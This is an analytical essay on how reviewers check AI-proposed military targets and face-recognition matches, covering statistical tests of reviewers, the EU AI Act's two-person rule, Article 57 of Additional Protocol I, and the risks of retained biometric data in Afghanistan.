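Manson also reports that the earliest Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. The Intercept doesn't say that these figures apply to Somalia, where the developers had obtained much of their first training footage. If 30% means only 30 of every 100 detections were right, a reviewer who approved 50 would have let through at least 20 errors. If the Pentagon kept records of approvals from those years, they could show whether the people using Maven questioned its detections.

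### When AI gives reviewers more time

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, American commanders say that AI supports the steps leading to an attack but does not control them. Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven's engineers had worked with military users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". He said that the number of people using the Pentagon's AI had quadrupled and that AI had shortened the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Iran campaign.

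Software can free time for checking. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes finding records in different databases and ten minutes judging them. If software finds the records in two minutes, she can spend 28 minutes judging each case, almost three times as long as before. She could also keep judging for ten minutes and get through two and a half times as many cases. Or her commander could cut the judging to one minute and expect ten times as many cases. With the same software, the commander decides whether to use the time saved for better checks or more targets.

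Stanley's evidence is about use and speed, so it doesn't show which of these happened. He could test whether the tools improved judgement by comparing the error rate and the minutes spent judging each case before and after Maven's introduction. Faster coordination is still valuable because it can save soldiers under attack and get a late warning about civilians to a pilot in time.

AI can also detect what people miss, as it did at Barisha. It could have helped in Kabul in 2021, where the footage showed a child before the launch. A program that searches only for children and other signs of civilians would give the reviewer a reason to stop. Its errors would usually only delay an attack, and because it searches for evidence against an attack, it would be less likely to repeat the errors of a program that searches for targets.

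It would still need testing before anyone relied on it. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes an experiment in which the research institute Vals AI gave current AI models recent satellite images of Minab and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building in 69% of ordinary trials. The task encouraged the models to find targets, so the result doesn't show how they would do if asked to look for schools. It does show that recent images and a current model can't replace an effective human check.

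### Inserting false matches

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers check is to give them some cases already known to be wrong. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. At the contested town, the known lookalikes mixed into the second reviewer's pairs can serve the same purpose.

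Suppose the shared review desk gets 300 inserted false matches over several weeks, and its reviewers accept none of them. Their true acceptance rate need not be zero, because they may have been lucky. If they accepted a share q of such cases, the chance of a perfect result would be:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

With q at 1%, this is about 4.9%. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a perfect result less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

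| Inserted false matches, all rejected | 95% upper bound on the true acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the reviewers accept a single one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The result holds only for cases as hard as the test cases. If the lookalikes are easy, reviewers may reject every one and still accept a fifth of the real false matches that closely resemble the traveller. The best test cases are false matches that the same software produced earlier and that fingerprints or DNA later exposed. They should also differ from one another. Thirty pairs shown to ten reviewers give 300 answers, but a bound calculated from those answers would be too optimistic, because everyone might find the same pairs easy.

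A desk can get a good overall result even if one of its reviewers is bad. If ten reviewers split 300 false matches, each sees 30. A reviewer who accepts 5% of false matches still has about a 21% chance of rejecting all 30, so a commander who wants to judge individuals needs to give each reviewer more cases.

Lookalikes also test for only one kind of error. A reviewer who spots every lookalike may never open the file behind the watchlist entry. The desk should insert other errors, such as a record that a court has overturned, a phone that belongs to a cousin or a mistranslated message. Showing that reviewers accept fewer than 1% of each of five kinds of error takes 1,500 inserted cases. For software like Lavender, testers could build the profile of a real civilian who scored highly for innocent reasons and see whether reviewers find those reasons.

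The desk should report these results separately from those on known true matches, because a single accuracy figure that includes many easy correct approvals could hide a high rate of wrongful ones.

The main objection to these tests is the time they take. Three hundred extra cases at half an hour each take 150 hours, and reviewers may resent being tested. At a small checkpoint with 145 real alerts in a few months, the tests would outnumber the alerts. Several checkpoints can share one desk and one set of tests, and a unit too small for this can test its reviewers in training. Training results are weaker evidence, since people are more careful when they know they are being tested.

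### Reading the ordinary records

Commanders can learn a lot without inserting anything, if the system logs what reviewers do. The easiest figure to collect is the share of proposals they reject. A low share may only mean that the software is good, so commanders need to compare it with an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 2%, eight errors in every 100 proposals get through even if every rejection is correct. At the checkpoint, where 100 of 145 alerts are false, a soldier who rejects only ten must be approving at least 90 false alerts about innocent travellers.

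Average review time can also mislead. If reviewers approve 90 cases in 20 seconds each and spend an hour and a half on each of the other ten, the average is over nine minutes. The log should show the full range of times and whether the reviewer opened the original evidence. Twenty seconds may be enough to approve an easy fingerprint match, but it isn't enough to read a file. A long review time is weaker evidence than a short one, because some reviewers will leave a file open without reading it once they know their commander monitors the times.

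The desk can also estimate how many approvals were wrong by having a trained examiner judge a sample blind. Suppose she receives 200 approved cases, mixed with rejected ones, and usually accepts 90% of true matches and 5% of false ones, as in the earlier invented example. If all 200 approvals were right, she would reject about 20 of them. If she rejects 30 instead, about 12 of the approvals were probably wrong. The desk should then look for new evidence on all 30, because she can't tell from her verdicts alone which approvals were wrong.

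Staff still need to find out what happened to the people concerned. After a detention, they can take fingerprints, ask why the person was on the list and record whether the identification was right. Where possible, they should do the same for a sample of the people they rejected, or they will not learn about missed matches.

After an attack, the outcome is much harder to establish, and the assumption that led to the attack can also affect the count of the dead. The Intercept reported in 2020 that, according to experts, looser American standards in Somalia might lead the military to count more civilians as combatants. If staff record everyone killed in a strike on a supposed fighter as a fighter, the process will appear to make no mistakes. Investigators should therefore examine evidence about the dead, such as accounts from families, hospitals and employers, before they read the original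 file.

Follow-up can also be slow. Airwars reports that the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the military had acknowledged were AI-assisted. The military conceded only in late 2024 that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A process that relied only on such findings could repeat an error for months before anyone noticed.

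People outside the chain of command should be able to see the logs and run their own tests. In a study note on the Iran campaign, the Royal Australian Air Force relays experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the staff and testing facilities to verify its AI systems independently. In September 2026, three senators asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to records of two reported AI failures, including the Minab strike. The material the senators released did not independently establish the failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out what legislators should ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Rejection rates, times per case and results on inserted errors would be good to request, because officials could supply them without naming a target.

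### When to stop

Commanders need to set the limits before the tests begin, because during a campaign there will always be a reason to carry on. The limit for starting to use a process should also differ from the limit for stopping it. If a commander wants an acceptance rate below 1%, it is reasonable to require reviewers to reject all 300 inserted test cases before starting. But a rule of stopping whenever reviewers accept one test case in 300 would end good processes too, because reviewers with a true acceptance rate of 0.5% would accept at least one about 78% of the time.

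For a process that leads to brief detentions, he could stop when reviewers accept seven or more of 300 test cases, which would happen only about 3% of the time if their true acceptance rate were 1%. For attacks, he should suspend approvals after a single accepted test case until someone finds out why it was accepted. This will cause some unnecessary delays, but an undetected fault can get people killed.

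Other signs should also halt approvals:

- The proposals waiting for review need more hours than the reviewers have. The commander should add reviewers or accept fewer proposals, and nobody should shorten the checks to clear the queue.
- Reviewers reject far fewer proposals than the known error rate implies.
- Someone confirms that an approved identification was wrong and that a person suffered serious harm. Cases that rest on the same kind of evidence should wait until the cause is clear.
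- The logs are missing, or the desk can no longer run tests.
- The software, the threshold or the population has changed since the last test. Results from one region may not hold in the next.

A halt stops only action that depends on the software's proposals. Soldiers can still defend themselves against someone shooting at them, and checkpoint staff can still ask travellers for their papers. Some wanted men will get through during the halt, so the commander should plan and practise a slower procedure that doesn't need the software.

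The authority to stop approvals should belong to an officer whose superiors don't judge her by the number of targets or detentions. Before approvals resume, she should have someone fix the cause of the failure and repeat the tests with new cases. Reviewers should also recheck everything they approved since the last test they passed, starting with people still in detention and targets not yet struck.

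## What the law requires of those who verify

From 2 December 2027, organisations in the European Union will need two people to confirm certain face and voice matches before acting on them. The law of armed conflict does not require a specific number of reviewers, even for an attack that will kill the person identified. Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and lawyers disagree about how much checking this requires when software proposes the target.

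### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Makers of such systems must also enable the people who oversee them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

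*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, bases the rule on the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The rule may demand little in practice, because the recital allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

Neither passage requires anyone to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, and two people who always make the same mistakes could still comply with the rule. The word "separately" should at least exclude a second person who signs only because the first one did, but an organisation that wants the full benefit of two checks has to make them independent itself. The rule doesn't require new evidence either, so two people could correctly confirm a match with a photograph that a clerk had filed under the wrong name.

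The rule also covers fewer searches than one might expect, because the identification has to be remote. In the European Commission's examples, the rule applies when stadium staff search ceiling-camera footage for the people who started a fight, and when a picture from the internet is compared with an index of other internet pictures. It does not apply to a camera at the stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors, because visitors take an active part by stepping in front of it.

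The traveller from the bus is in much the same position as the stadium visitor, since he also stood in front of a camera. He had less choice than the visitor did, so a lawyer could argue that he didn't actively participate. But if the Commission's reading of the stadium case also applies to him, civilian guards could run the same search at a gate without a second reviewer. The two-person rule also wouldn't cover a system that rates people by their phones and contacts, since it doesn't use biometrics.

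The two-person requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police in a country without such a law would still need two people. But the exception is large, because people can lose their liberty or their asylum claim over a false match in these fields.

*Article 2* of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An army using such a system is therefore outside the Act, and so is a private contractor working for it. According to *Recital 24*, public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities.

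Whether the Act applies depends on how software is used, so it can cover one use of a product and not another. If an army lends its face search to police who are looking for a burglar, or to a charity tracing missing children, the Act covers that use. It doesn't cover an army's use of a product made for the police to find enemy fighters. The hardest cases are likely to involve security services. A post on Verfassungsblog points out that it is difficult in practice to separate national security, which is excluded, from public security, which isn't.

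No organisation has to follow the two-person rule yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 under amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the date. The rule will cover systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that installs a face search in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rule applies.

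### Indiana's rule on other evidence

Indiana's legislators asked for another kind of evidence instead of another reviewer. Under the provision that Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) reproduces, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). (Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.)

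Face recognition software may select an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, and a witness may then pick him for the same reason. Evidence such as a payment record from the scene doesn't depend on his face. Suppose a face match has a 31% chance of being right, and investigators find something that is ten times as likely to turn up if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The chance rises to about 82% before the witness sees any pictures. If she then picks him from a lineup, and the software found him in the largest gallery that Argueta and colleagues tested, the chance rises to about 92%. Without the other evidence, her pick would raise it to only 55%.

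Argueta and colleagues list nine people whom American police wrongly arrested after a witness picked the wrong person from such a lineup, and they think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known cases. The law's weakness is that it doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be. An officer might argue that the suspect lives nearby and has a previous conviction, which would be true of many innocent people.

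The Indiana Lawyer (2025) reports that the law also implements three of four nationally endorsed standards for lineups: fillers who resemble the witness's description, a record of how confident the witness was, and a warning that the culprit may not be there. That list doesn't include having the lineup run by someone who doesn't know which person is the suspect. The February committee version, the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025), had required this, so legislators seem to have dropped it before the final vote. That would be a real loss, since a detective who knows whom the software chose can unintentionally reveal it to the witness.

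The committee version also required a recent photograph of the suspect, which Detroit police didn't use in Porcha Woodruff's case. It allowed a defendant to present a breach of the procedure as evidence of misidentification. This is a useful penalty for a verification rule because it gives someone harmed by a skipped check a reason to find out about it.

### What attackers must do under Article 57

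Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main rule on verifying targets. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or anyone or anything under special protection. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also part of customary law. If so, it binds those two states and applies in civil wars as well.

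The drafters discussed the word "feasible" at length. Lawyers usually take it to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military circumstances. A patrol under fire may only be able to look through binoculars. Staff who choose a building a month ahead can order new satellite pictures, so the law requires much more of them.

Most legal writing about decision-support software concentrates on the officer who approves the proposal, and on how much time and knowledge that officer has. Wolf argues that the duty begins much earlier. Its purpose is to make it less likely that someone attacks a civilian by mistake, and decisions made long before the officer sees a name can raise or lower that likelihood. He divides the process into these stages:

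| Stage | How it could put the electrician on the target list | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers treat everyone who ever sold goods to the group as a lawful target | Examine what makes each class of people targetable |
| Choice of method | The army uses software that makes more errors than its analysts do | Use the analysts, or both |
| Choice of signs | The software counts phone calls with members, and his customers include some | Find signs that separate members from tradesmen |
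| Classification | A fault in the program gives him a score he should not have | Test the program, and have a person check something it didn't use |
| Identification and location | He borrows a member's phone | Confirm who is carrying it |

(The electrician and his examples are invented.)

Wolf argues that the duty to verify includes identifying the right target during an attack, not only establishing beforehand that it is military. Much of the older commentary concentrates on whether a target is military, and someone could object that finding the right one is a matter of competence rather than law. Wolf gives the example of a factory that analysts have carefully established makes weapons. The air force then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty ended with the analysts, careless identification could lawfully undo all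 their work. He also cites the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which expected commanders to gather intelligence on potential targets and to use available technical means to identify them properly during operations.

This part of the argument is convincing. Classifying someone else correctly does not help a family whose house the army then bombs, and the treaty's wording does not limit the duty to the last person who looks at a screen.

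The earlier stages matter partly because they shape which signs the software uses to identify fighters. Wolf imagines a program trained on data in which most fighters belonged to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The program might treat the fighters' ethnicity or style of dress as a sign of membership in the armed group. If the army then used it in a region where civilians shared the fighters' ethnicity, it would wrongly flag many more civilians as members. The people who chose the training data could have noticed this pattern, which an officer reviewing one name at a time may never see.

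### When measuring errors becomes a duty

The first precaution Wolf suggests is establishing the share of false positives. An army needs this figure to tell whether it may lawfully use the system at all, even though measuring errors doesn't itself remove anyone from a target list. If a very high share of the people proposed are civilians and reviewers don't correct this, Wolf says, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids regardless of military advantage.

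Below that level, the error rate largely determines whether a further check is feasible. By Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost. Suppose a second reviewer, spending half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed targets, catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the lawful targets. (These figures are invented.)

| | 100 of the 1,000 are civilians | 10 of the 1,000 are civilians |
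|---|---|---|
| Civilians the reviewer removes | 50 | 5 |
| Lawful targets the reviewer rejects | 90 | 99 |
| Lawful targets lost for each civilian spared | About 2 | About 20 |
| Working hours | 500 | 500 |

In the first case, an army would struggle to justify leaving out the review. In the second, a commander could at least argue for leaving it out, though he would probably do better to seek more evidence on the rejected cases than to drop them. A commander who has never measured the error rate doesn't know which case applies.

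Wolf presents measuring a list's error rate as a possible precaution, and by his own test it is compulsory only when feasible. It should usually be feasible, because the work required hardly depends on the length of the list. Checking each name in a random sample of 300 twice, for half an hour each time, takes 300 working hours. Checking every name this way on a list as long as the one reported for Lavender would take 37,000. If 30 of the 300 names were wrong, the error rate for the whole list would probably lie between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to decide whether the list needs more work. The checkers would need good evidence about those 300 people, and in enemy territory they may not have it for all of them. They could still report how many names they could not confirm.

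### Objections about military cost

Wolf accepts much of the simplest objection, that armies can't fight if they have to check everything. Precautions can slow an operation, endanger soldiers or let a target escape, and a state may consider these effects when deciding which precautions to take. It may not weigh them against the basic prohibition on attacking civilian objects, so an army can't lawfully bomb a house it knows to be civilian even if sparing it would have those effects.

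Critics could also object that his test demands too little. "Practically possible" seems to refer to what staff are able to do, but weighing benefits against costs lets a state skip a check it could easily have carried out because it values the time more. (In the sentence that states the test, Wolf refers to the military costs of not taking the measure, but his examples show that he means the costs of taking it.) Some weighing is unavoidable, since states have long said that military considerations count. But there is no natural unit for the comparison and no agreement on how many hours of delay equal one life, and the officer who does the weighing belongs to the side that bears the military costs.

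A third difficulty is that an army can create its own shortage of time. If it buys software that proposes 1,000 targets a day and employs five reviewers, they can't spend half an hour on each target. On Wolf's account, the army may still have failed in its duty, because choosing the method of classification is itself a stage at which it must take feasible precautions. A court that looked only at the final minutes before an attack would miss the army's earlier choices about speed and staffing, and would in effect reward armies for understaffing.

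### How certain an attacker must be

After taking these precautions, an attacker may still doubt whether a person is a civilian. Article 50(1) of the same Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Some doubt always remains, so if any doubt were enough, nobody could lawfully attack a fighter out of uniform.

States have tried to limit the rule. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more demanding. Under it, people who plan attacks must ask for more information even if their doubt is slight. The two positions can be combined, since a slight doubt can oblige an officer to keep checking and the attack can be forbidden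 if substantial doubt remains afterwards.

The US Defense Department used to deny that the presumption of civilian status was a rule of customary law. In July 2023 it revised its law of war manual, which now directs commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision leaves open how much information is enough to overcome the presumption.

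Software makes the question harder to avoid because it attaches a number to each person. Wolf imagines ten signs of membership in an armed group. Someone who shows all ten has a 90% chance of being a member. With nine signs the chance falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it falls to 70%. A sign that counts against membership can outweigh the rest. Someone who shows the other signs but is a woman might have only a 0.1% chance of being a member. Wolf asks what probability is sufficient but doesn't name one.

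Many lawyers prefer to ask whether a reasonable commander would have believed that the person was a lawful target. This test allows for evidence that nobody can express as a percentage, and it can require more certainty when the stakes are higher or more time is available, much as the comparison of harms does. Critics reply that a flexible standard is easy to apply too loosely, and that people can make almost any belief sound reasonable after an attack.

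A fixed percentage would be easier to enforce, but it would depend on scores that may be wrong. If the software was tested on a different population, a score of 90% might mean a true probability of 60%. Even if the 90% is correct, an army that attacks 100 such people should expect ten of them to be civilians. Since Article 50(1) protects each person individually, an officer who knows that figure has a reason to doubt every name on the list until someone checks it. In practice, the strongest conclusion this supports is that officers shouldn't rely on a score alone when there is time to look for other evidence.

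### Whether Article 57 implies a number of reviewers

Someone could argue that Article 57 already requires two reviewers for a planned attack. If an army has a second analyst available, and an independent check is known to catch errors, then omitting that check means not doing everything feasible. A fixed number of reviewers is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count signatures long after the event, whereas "everything feasible" leaves room for argument about what staff could have known and done. It is also strange that no treaty requires a second person to confirm the target of an attack, given that European law will require two people to confirm the identity of someone suspected of starting a fight in a stadium.

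The first argument against requiring a fixed number of reviewers is that states agreed on a text whose standard covers every kind of attack, including those where a soldier is alone and can't find a second reviewer. A commander might also treat a minimum of two as all the law demands and stop there when a third check was feasible. A single reviewer who telephoned the hospital might save a life, while two who read the same wrong file would meet the requirement without protecting anyone.

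The arguments against a universal number of reviewers are stronger. Still, when an army plans an attack based on a software proposal, a second, independent check is usually feasible, so an army that has only one person review the proposal should have to explain why. States could make a second check the default in their own orders without amending the treaty, and they could specify what the second person must examine.

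### Prisoners and the dead

Article 57 applies to attacks, so it doesn't cover soldiers detaining the traveller. In wars between states, other treaties require checks after capture. Under Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention, someone who has taken part in fighting and whose right to prisoner-of-war status is in doubt is protected as a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal decides. Under Article 43 of the Fourth Convention, a foreign civilian interned on the detaining state's own territory has the right to have a court or board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. A tribunal can also ask why the traveller's name was on the watchlist.

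Article 17 of the First Geneva Convention requires a careful examination of enemy bodies before burial, to confirm death and establish identity. The 1949 Convention contains nothing about software or a second expert, but a face search on a phone is hard to describe as a careful examination of a body when fingerprints, teeth or DNA are available.

### Responsibility when several people approve

Suppose a soldier checks a target's face, an analyst reads the file and a commander orders the attack, but the man killed turns out to be a civilian electrician. More than one of the three may be to blame, and so may the state, because the law judges the state's responsibility and each individual's guilt separately.

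Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The state is responsible whichever of the three made the mistake, even if the software misled them. If it failed to do what was feasible, it can't defend itself by citing how many people signed.

The commander may rely on others, since he can't personally examine every face and file. The ICRC's commentary accepts this, but states that he remains just as responsible and has to ask for more information when in doubt. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, a superior can also be responsible for subordinates' breaches if he had information that should have alerted him and took no feasible measures against them. Test results showing that reviewers approve a fifth of known errors could be such information. A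 commander who receives these results and keeps approving targets at the same pace is in a worse legal position than one who could not have known about the errors.

Each reviewer is responsible for his own part of the verification. He meets that responsibility by comparing two photographs honestly, even if he makes an error that most people would make, but not by pressing "approve" without opening them. Whether he counts as someone who "plans" an attack under Article 57 may depend on how much his approval affects the decision to attack. An army can remove some of that uncertainty by writing down what each person has to check, because if a signature means only "seen", everyone can assume that someone else did the checking.

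Attacking civilians by mistake is not in itself a crime. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully, and in the Galić case of 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. It also held that in doubtful cases the prosecution must prove that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. An attacker must therefore presume civilian status when in doubt, but the prosecution can't rely on that presumption to prove guilt. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires.

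An honest mistake can therefore protect an individual from prison even when the state has broken the law. It offers less protection to someone who deliberately avoided learning the facts. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and refuses to look at the files is taking a known risk with other people's lives, and a court might call that reckless.

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how responsibility for a mistaken strike can be divided. Wolf cites it as a misidentification, since the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid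 China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

That outcome may be fair to each individual, but it gives people in a long chain little reason to catch the previous person's mistake. Adding reviewers can make this worse, because while each signature may reduce the chance of an error, it also makes it harder to show that any one person was reckless. Separate written findings from each reviewer help with both problems, because reviewers have to look at the evidence and an investigator can see where the process failed.

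### Rules for weapons and for software that only advises

Much of the diplomacy on military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems can fall outside rules on such weapons, even when a person reviews their output only briefly.

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A drone that points out possible targets to its operator can count as semi-autonomous. A separate planning program that adds names to a list isn't a weapon system, so the directive doesn't clearly cover it. The human judgment requirement also doesn't specify how long to spend on each target or how many people must review it.

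The ICRC has gone further, calling in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on all others. It treats advisory software separately. Two of its specialists argued in 2024 that AI should support human decisions in war without replacing them, and the ICRC raised the duty to verify targets in a submission to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. Wolf cites both. If states accepted that AI should not replace human decisions, they would have to show that the person who approves a target made their own decision.

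States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to work out elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons for a review conference set for November 2026. The group's task doesn't cover software that only advises, so the agreement could ban a machine that fires by itself without restricting one that proposes 1,000 names a day to a tired officer. Negotiators could close part of this gap by defining human control in terms of what the person must be able to examine and reject. An approval given without looking would then not count as human control in either kind of system.

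Developers can also set their own conditions. A contract could require the customer to have two trained people review each match and to keep logs, and could allow the company to suspend the service if the customer fails to do either. Clearview's position that a match should only be a starting point would have much more force as a contract term. The company would need a way to check whether the army complied, but armies are unlikely to show a supplier their target files.

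Suppliers can also change such terms easily. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military and warfare uses from its usage policy without needing any legislature's approval. A man whom soldiers wrongly detained normally can't sue under their army's contract with a software company. Contract terms can restrain a customer who needs the product if the supplier is willing to lose the sale, but they don't transfer the duty to verify. An attacker who relies on a supplier's assurance that its software is accurate must still do everything feasible to check the target.

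## Ethical objections that better checking does not remove

If every check worked perfectly, soldiers would detain only people who belonged on the watchlist, and every family would bury the right body. But the army would still hold records of people who never agreed to be in them and act on accusations that nobody outside it could see.

### Records that outlast the war

Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* reports a former Afghan military commander's account of how Taliban fighters came for him at night in November 2021 and held him for 12 days. They scanned his irises with an American handheld device that he recognised from his own service, and told him they would kill him if they could confirm that he had been in the military. The device found no match and they let him go, but a correct match would probably have led to his death.

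The US Defense Department set up its central biometric database in 2004, partly to record Afghans and Iraqis who might be a security risk. It came to include Afghans who applied for jobs on American bases or worked on American-funded projects, and it holds records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. An American military guide told troops to enrol everyone living in their area and to note each person's tribe or clan.

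Accounts differ on how much of this the Taliban obtained. They reportedly captured some of the handheld devices, which could store several thousand profiles and show which US agency a person had worked for. One former official said the Taliban could use the army and police payroll system, while a former government adviser heard from technical staff that they had lost access a week before Kabul fell and believed the Americans had removed the servers. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* also urged caution in 2022. The danger was known long before the withdrawal. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites local reports from 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, scanning the passengers and executing those they identified as members of the security forces, though nobody has established where they got the data.

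The objection from consent is that people should have a say in who keeps records of their faces and irises, because they can't replace them and a record can expose them for life. Clearview gives the people in its gallery no say, and Hill (2022) notes in *Facial Recognition Goes to War* that five countries had declared its use of people's photographs without consent illegal. Travellers at checkpoints have little more choice, since refusing the camera may mean missing the bus. Some Afghans lied to protect themselves, including five judges who told Human Rights Watch that they had hidden their profession when they registered for identity cards.

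One reply is that consent is the wrong standard for a war, because an army may look for a bomb-maker without his consent. That justifies comparing every traveller's face with the watchlist, but not keeping the photographs of the 99,950 travellers who aren't on it. The army could delete those within hours, except for the few it needs to investigate a disputed match.

American policy allows much longer storage. Biometric Update's *US Army’s new battlefield biometrics system raises security, data retention questions* cites a schedule under which the Defense Department destroys biometric records after 110 years, or when it no longer needs them, whichever is later. The US Army began fielding new collection kits in 2026. The commercial products in these kits have security features, but public documents don't show which features soldiers switch on, or whether anyone could disable a captured kit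 without a network connection.

Data can also leak without a military defeat. In February 2022, a British defence ministry employee sent out a file that seemed to list about 150 Afghan applicants for relocation but contained more than 18,500, according to Khaama Press' *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (2026). Many were asking for protection because they had helped British forces.

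### People who pass the camera every day

Equal error rates don't give people equal risk, because someone who passes the camera more often gets more false alerts. Suppose 10,000 people live around the checkpoint and pass it 200 times a year, while 90,000 people from elsewhere pass it twice. With the original watchlist and the same false match rate for everybody, each search has a 0.1% chance of a false alert. Suppose also that one reviewer wrongly accepts 21% of those alerts, the same rate as the untrained volunteers with the hardest pairs.

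| | Searches a year | False alerts | False alerts the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 local people | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 420 |
| 90,000 people from elsewhere | 180,000 | 180 | 38 |

Local people make up 10% of the travellers, and 92% of the false alerts are about them. A better reviewer would reduce the number of false alerts about both local people and other travellers, but local people's share would still be 92%.

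The alerts would also affect fewer people than these totals suggest, because a man who resembles someone on the list will keep resembling him. If the software gave each person the same result every time, all 2,000 local alerts would come from ten people, who would set off an alert on every trip. Perfect reviewers would never let soldiers detain these people, but each of the ten would still wait for a reviewer 200 times a year.

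An army can answer that it puts checkpoints where the bombs go off, so the people it searches most also gain most from a bomb-maker's arrest. That is often true and can justify more searches, but it doesn't help the ten lookalikes much. The army could record that it has already cleared them, but then it would have to keep permanent files on ten innocent people. A card that they carry, which the device checks in a one-to-one comparison, would avoid some of that record-keeping.

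Police searches have shown a similar concentration. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that Detroit's police used face recognition almost exclusively on Black suspects, and that the police chief admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. Detroit has the largest share of Black residents of any US city, so the racial pattern alone doesn't prove that officers chose unfairly whom to search. Even so, Black residents bore nearly all the mistakes.

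### Accusations that the accused can't see

People can't correct a file they don't know exists. The UN Human Rights Committee, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that people should be able to learn what data authorities hold about them and why, and to have errors corrected. Military databases contain errors that only the people concerned could notice. Federal auditors found in 2012 that about 4,000 biometric records from Afghanistan had become separated from their identities, although Biometric Update adds that the Defense Department later corrected its procedures.

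Armies have good reasons for secrecy. A bomb-maker who learns that he is on the list will change his route, and his file may expose an informer. No one owes a fighter a hearing before attacking him in battle, either. These reasons are much weaker once a man is in custody or has applied for a job, because the army no longer needs to surprise him and can at least tell him the substance of the accusation.

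Green objects to laws that let people request human review of an automated decision, because the request comes after the harm and many people lack the knowledge or means to make it. An army could do more without revealing its list, by letting an independent advocate challenge a sample of the entries and by having each entry lapse unless someone renewed it with reasons. But the advocate wouldn't know, for example, that a traveller on the list was in hospital on the day of a bombing. Even if every entry were right, people outside the army would have to trust its claim that they were.

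### Killing someone because of a profile

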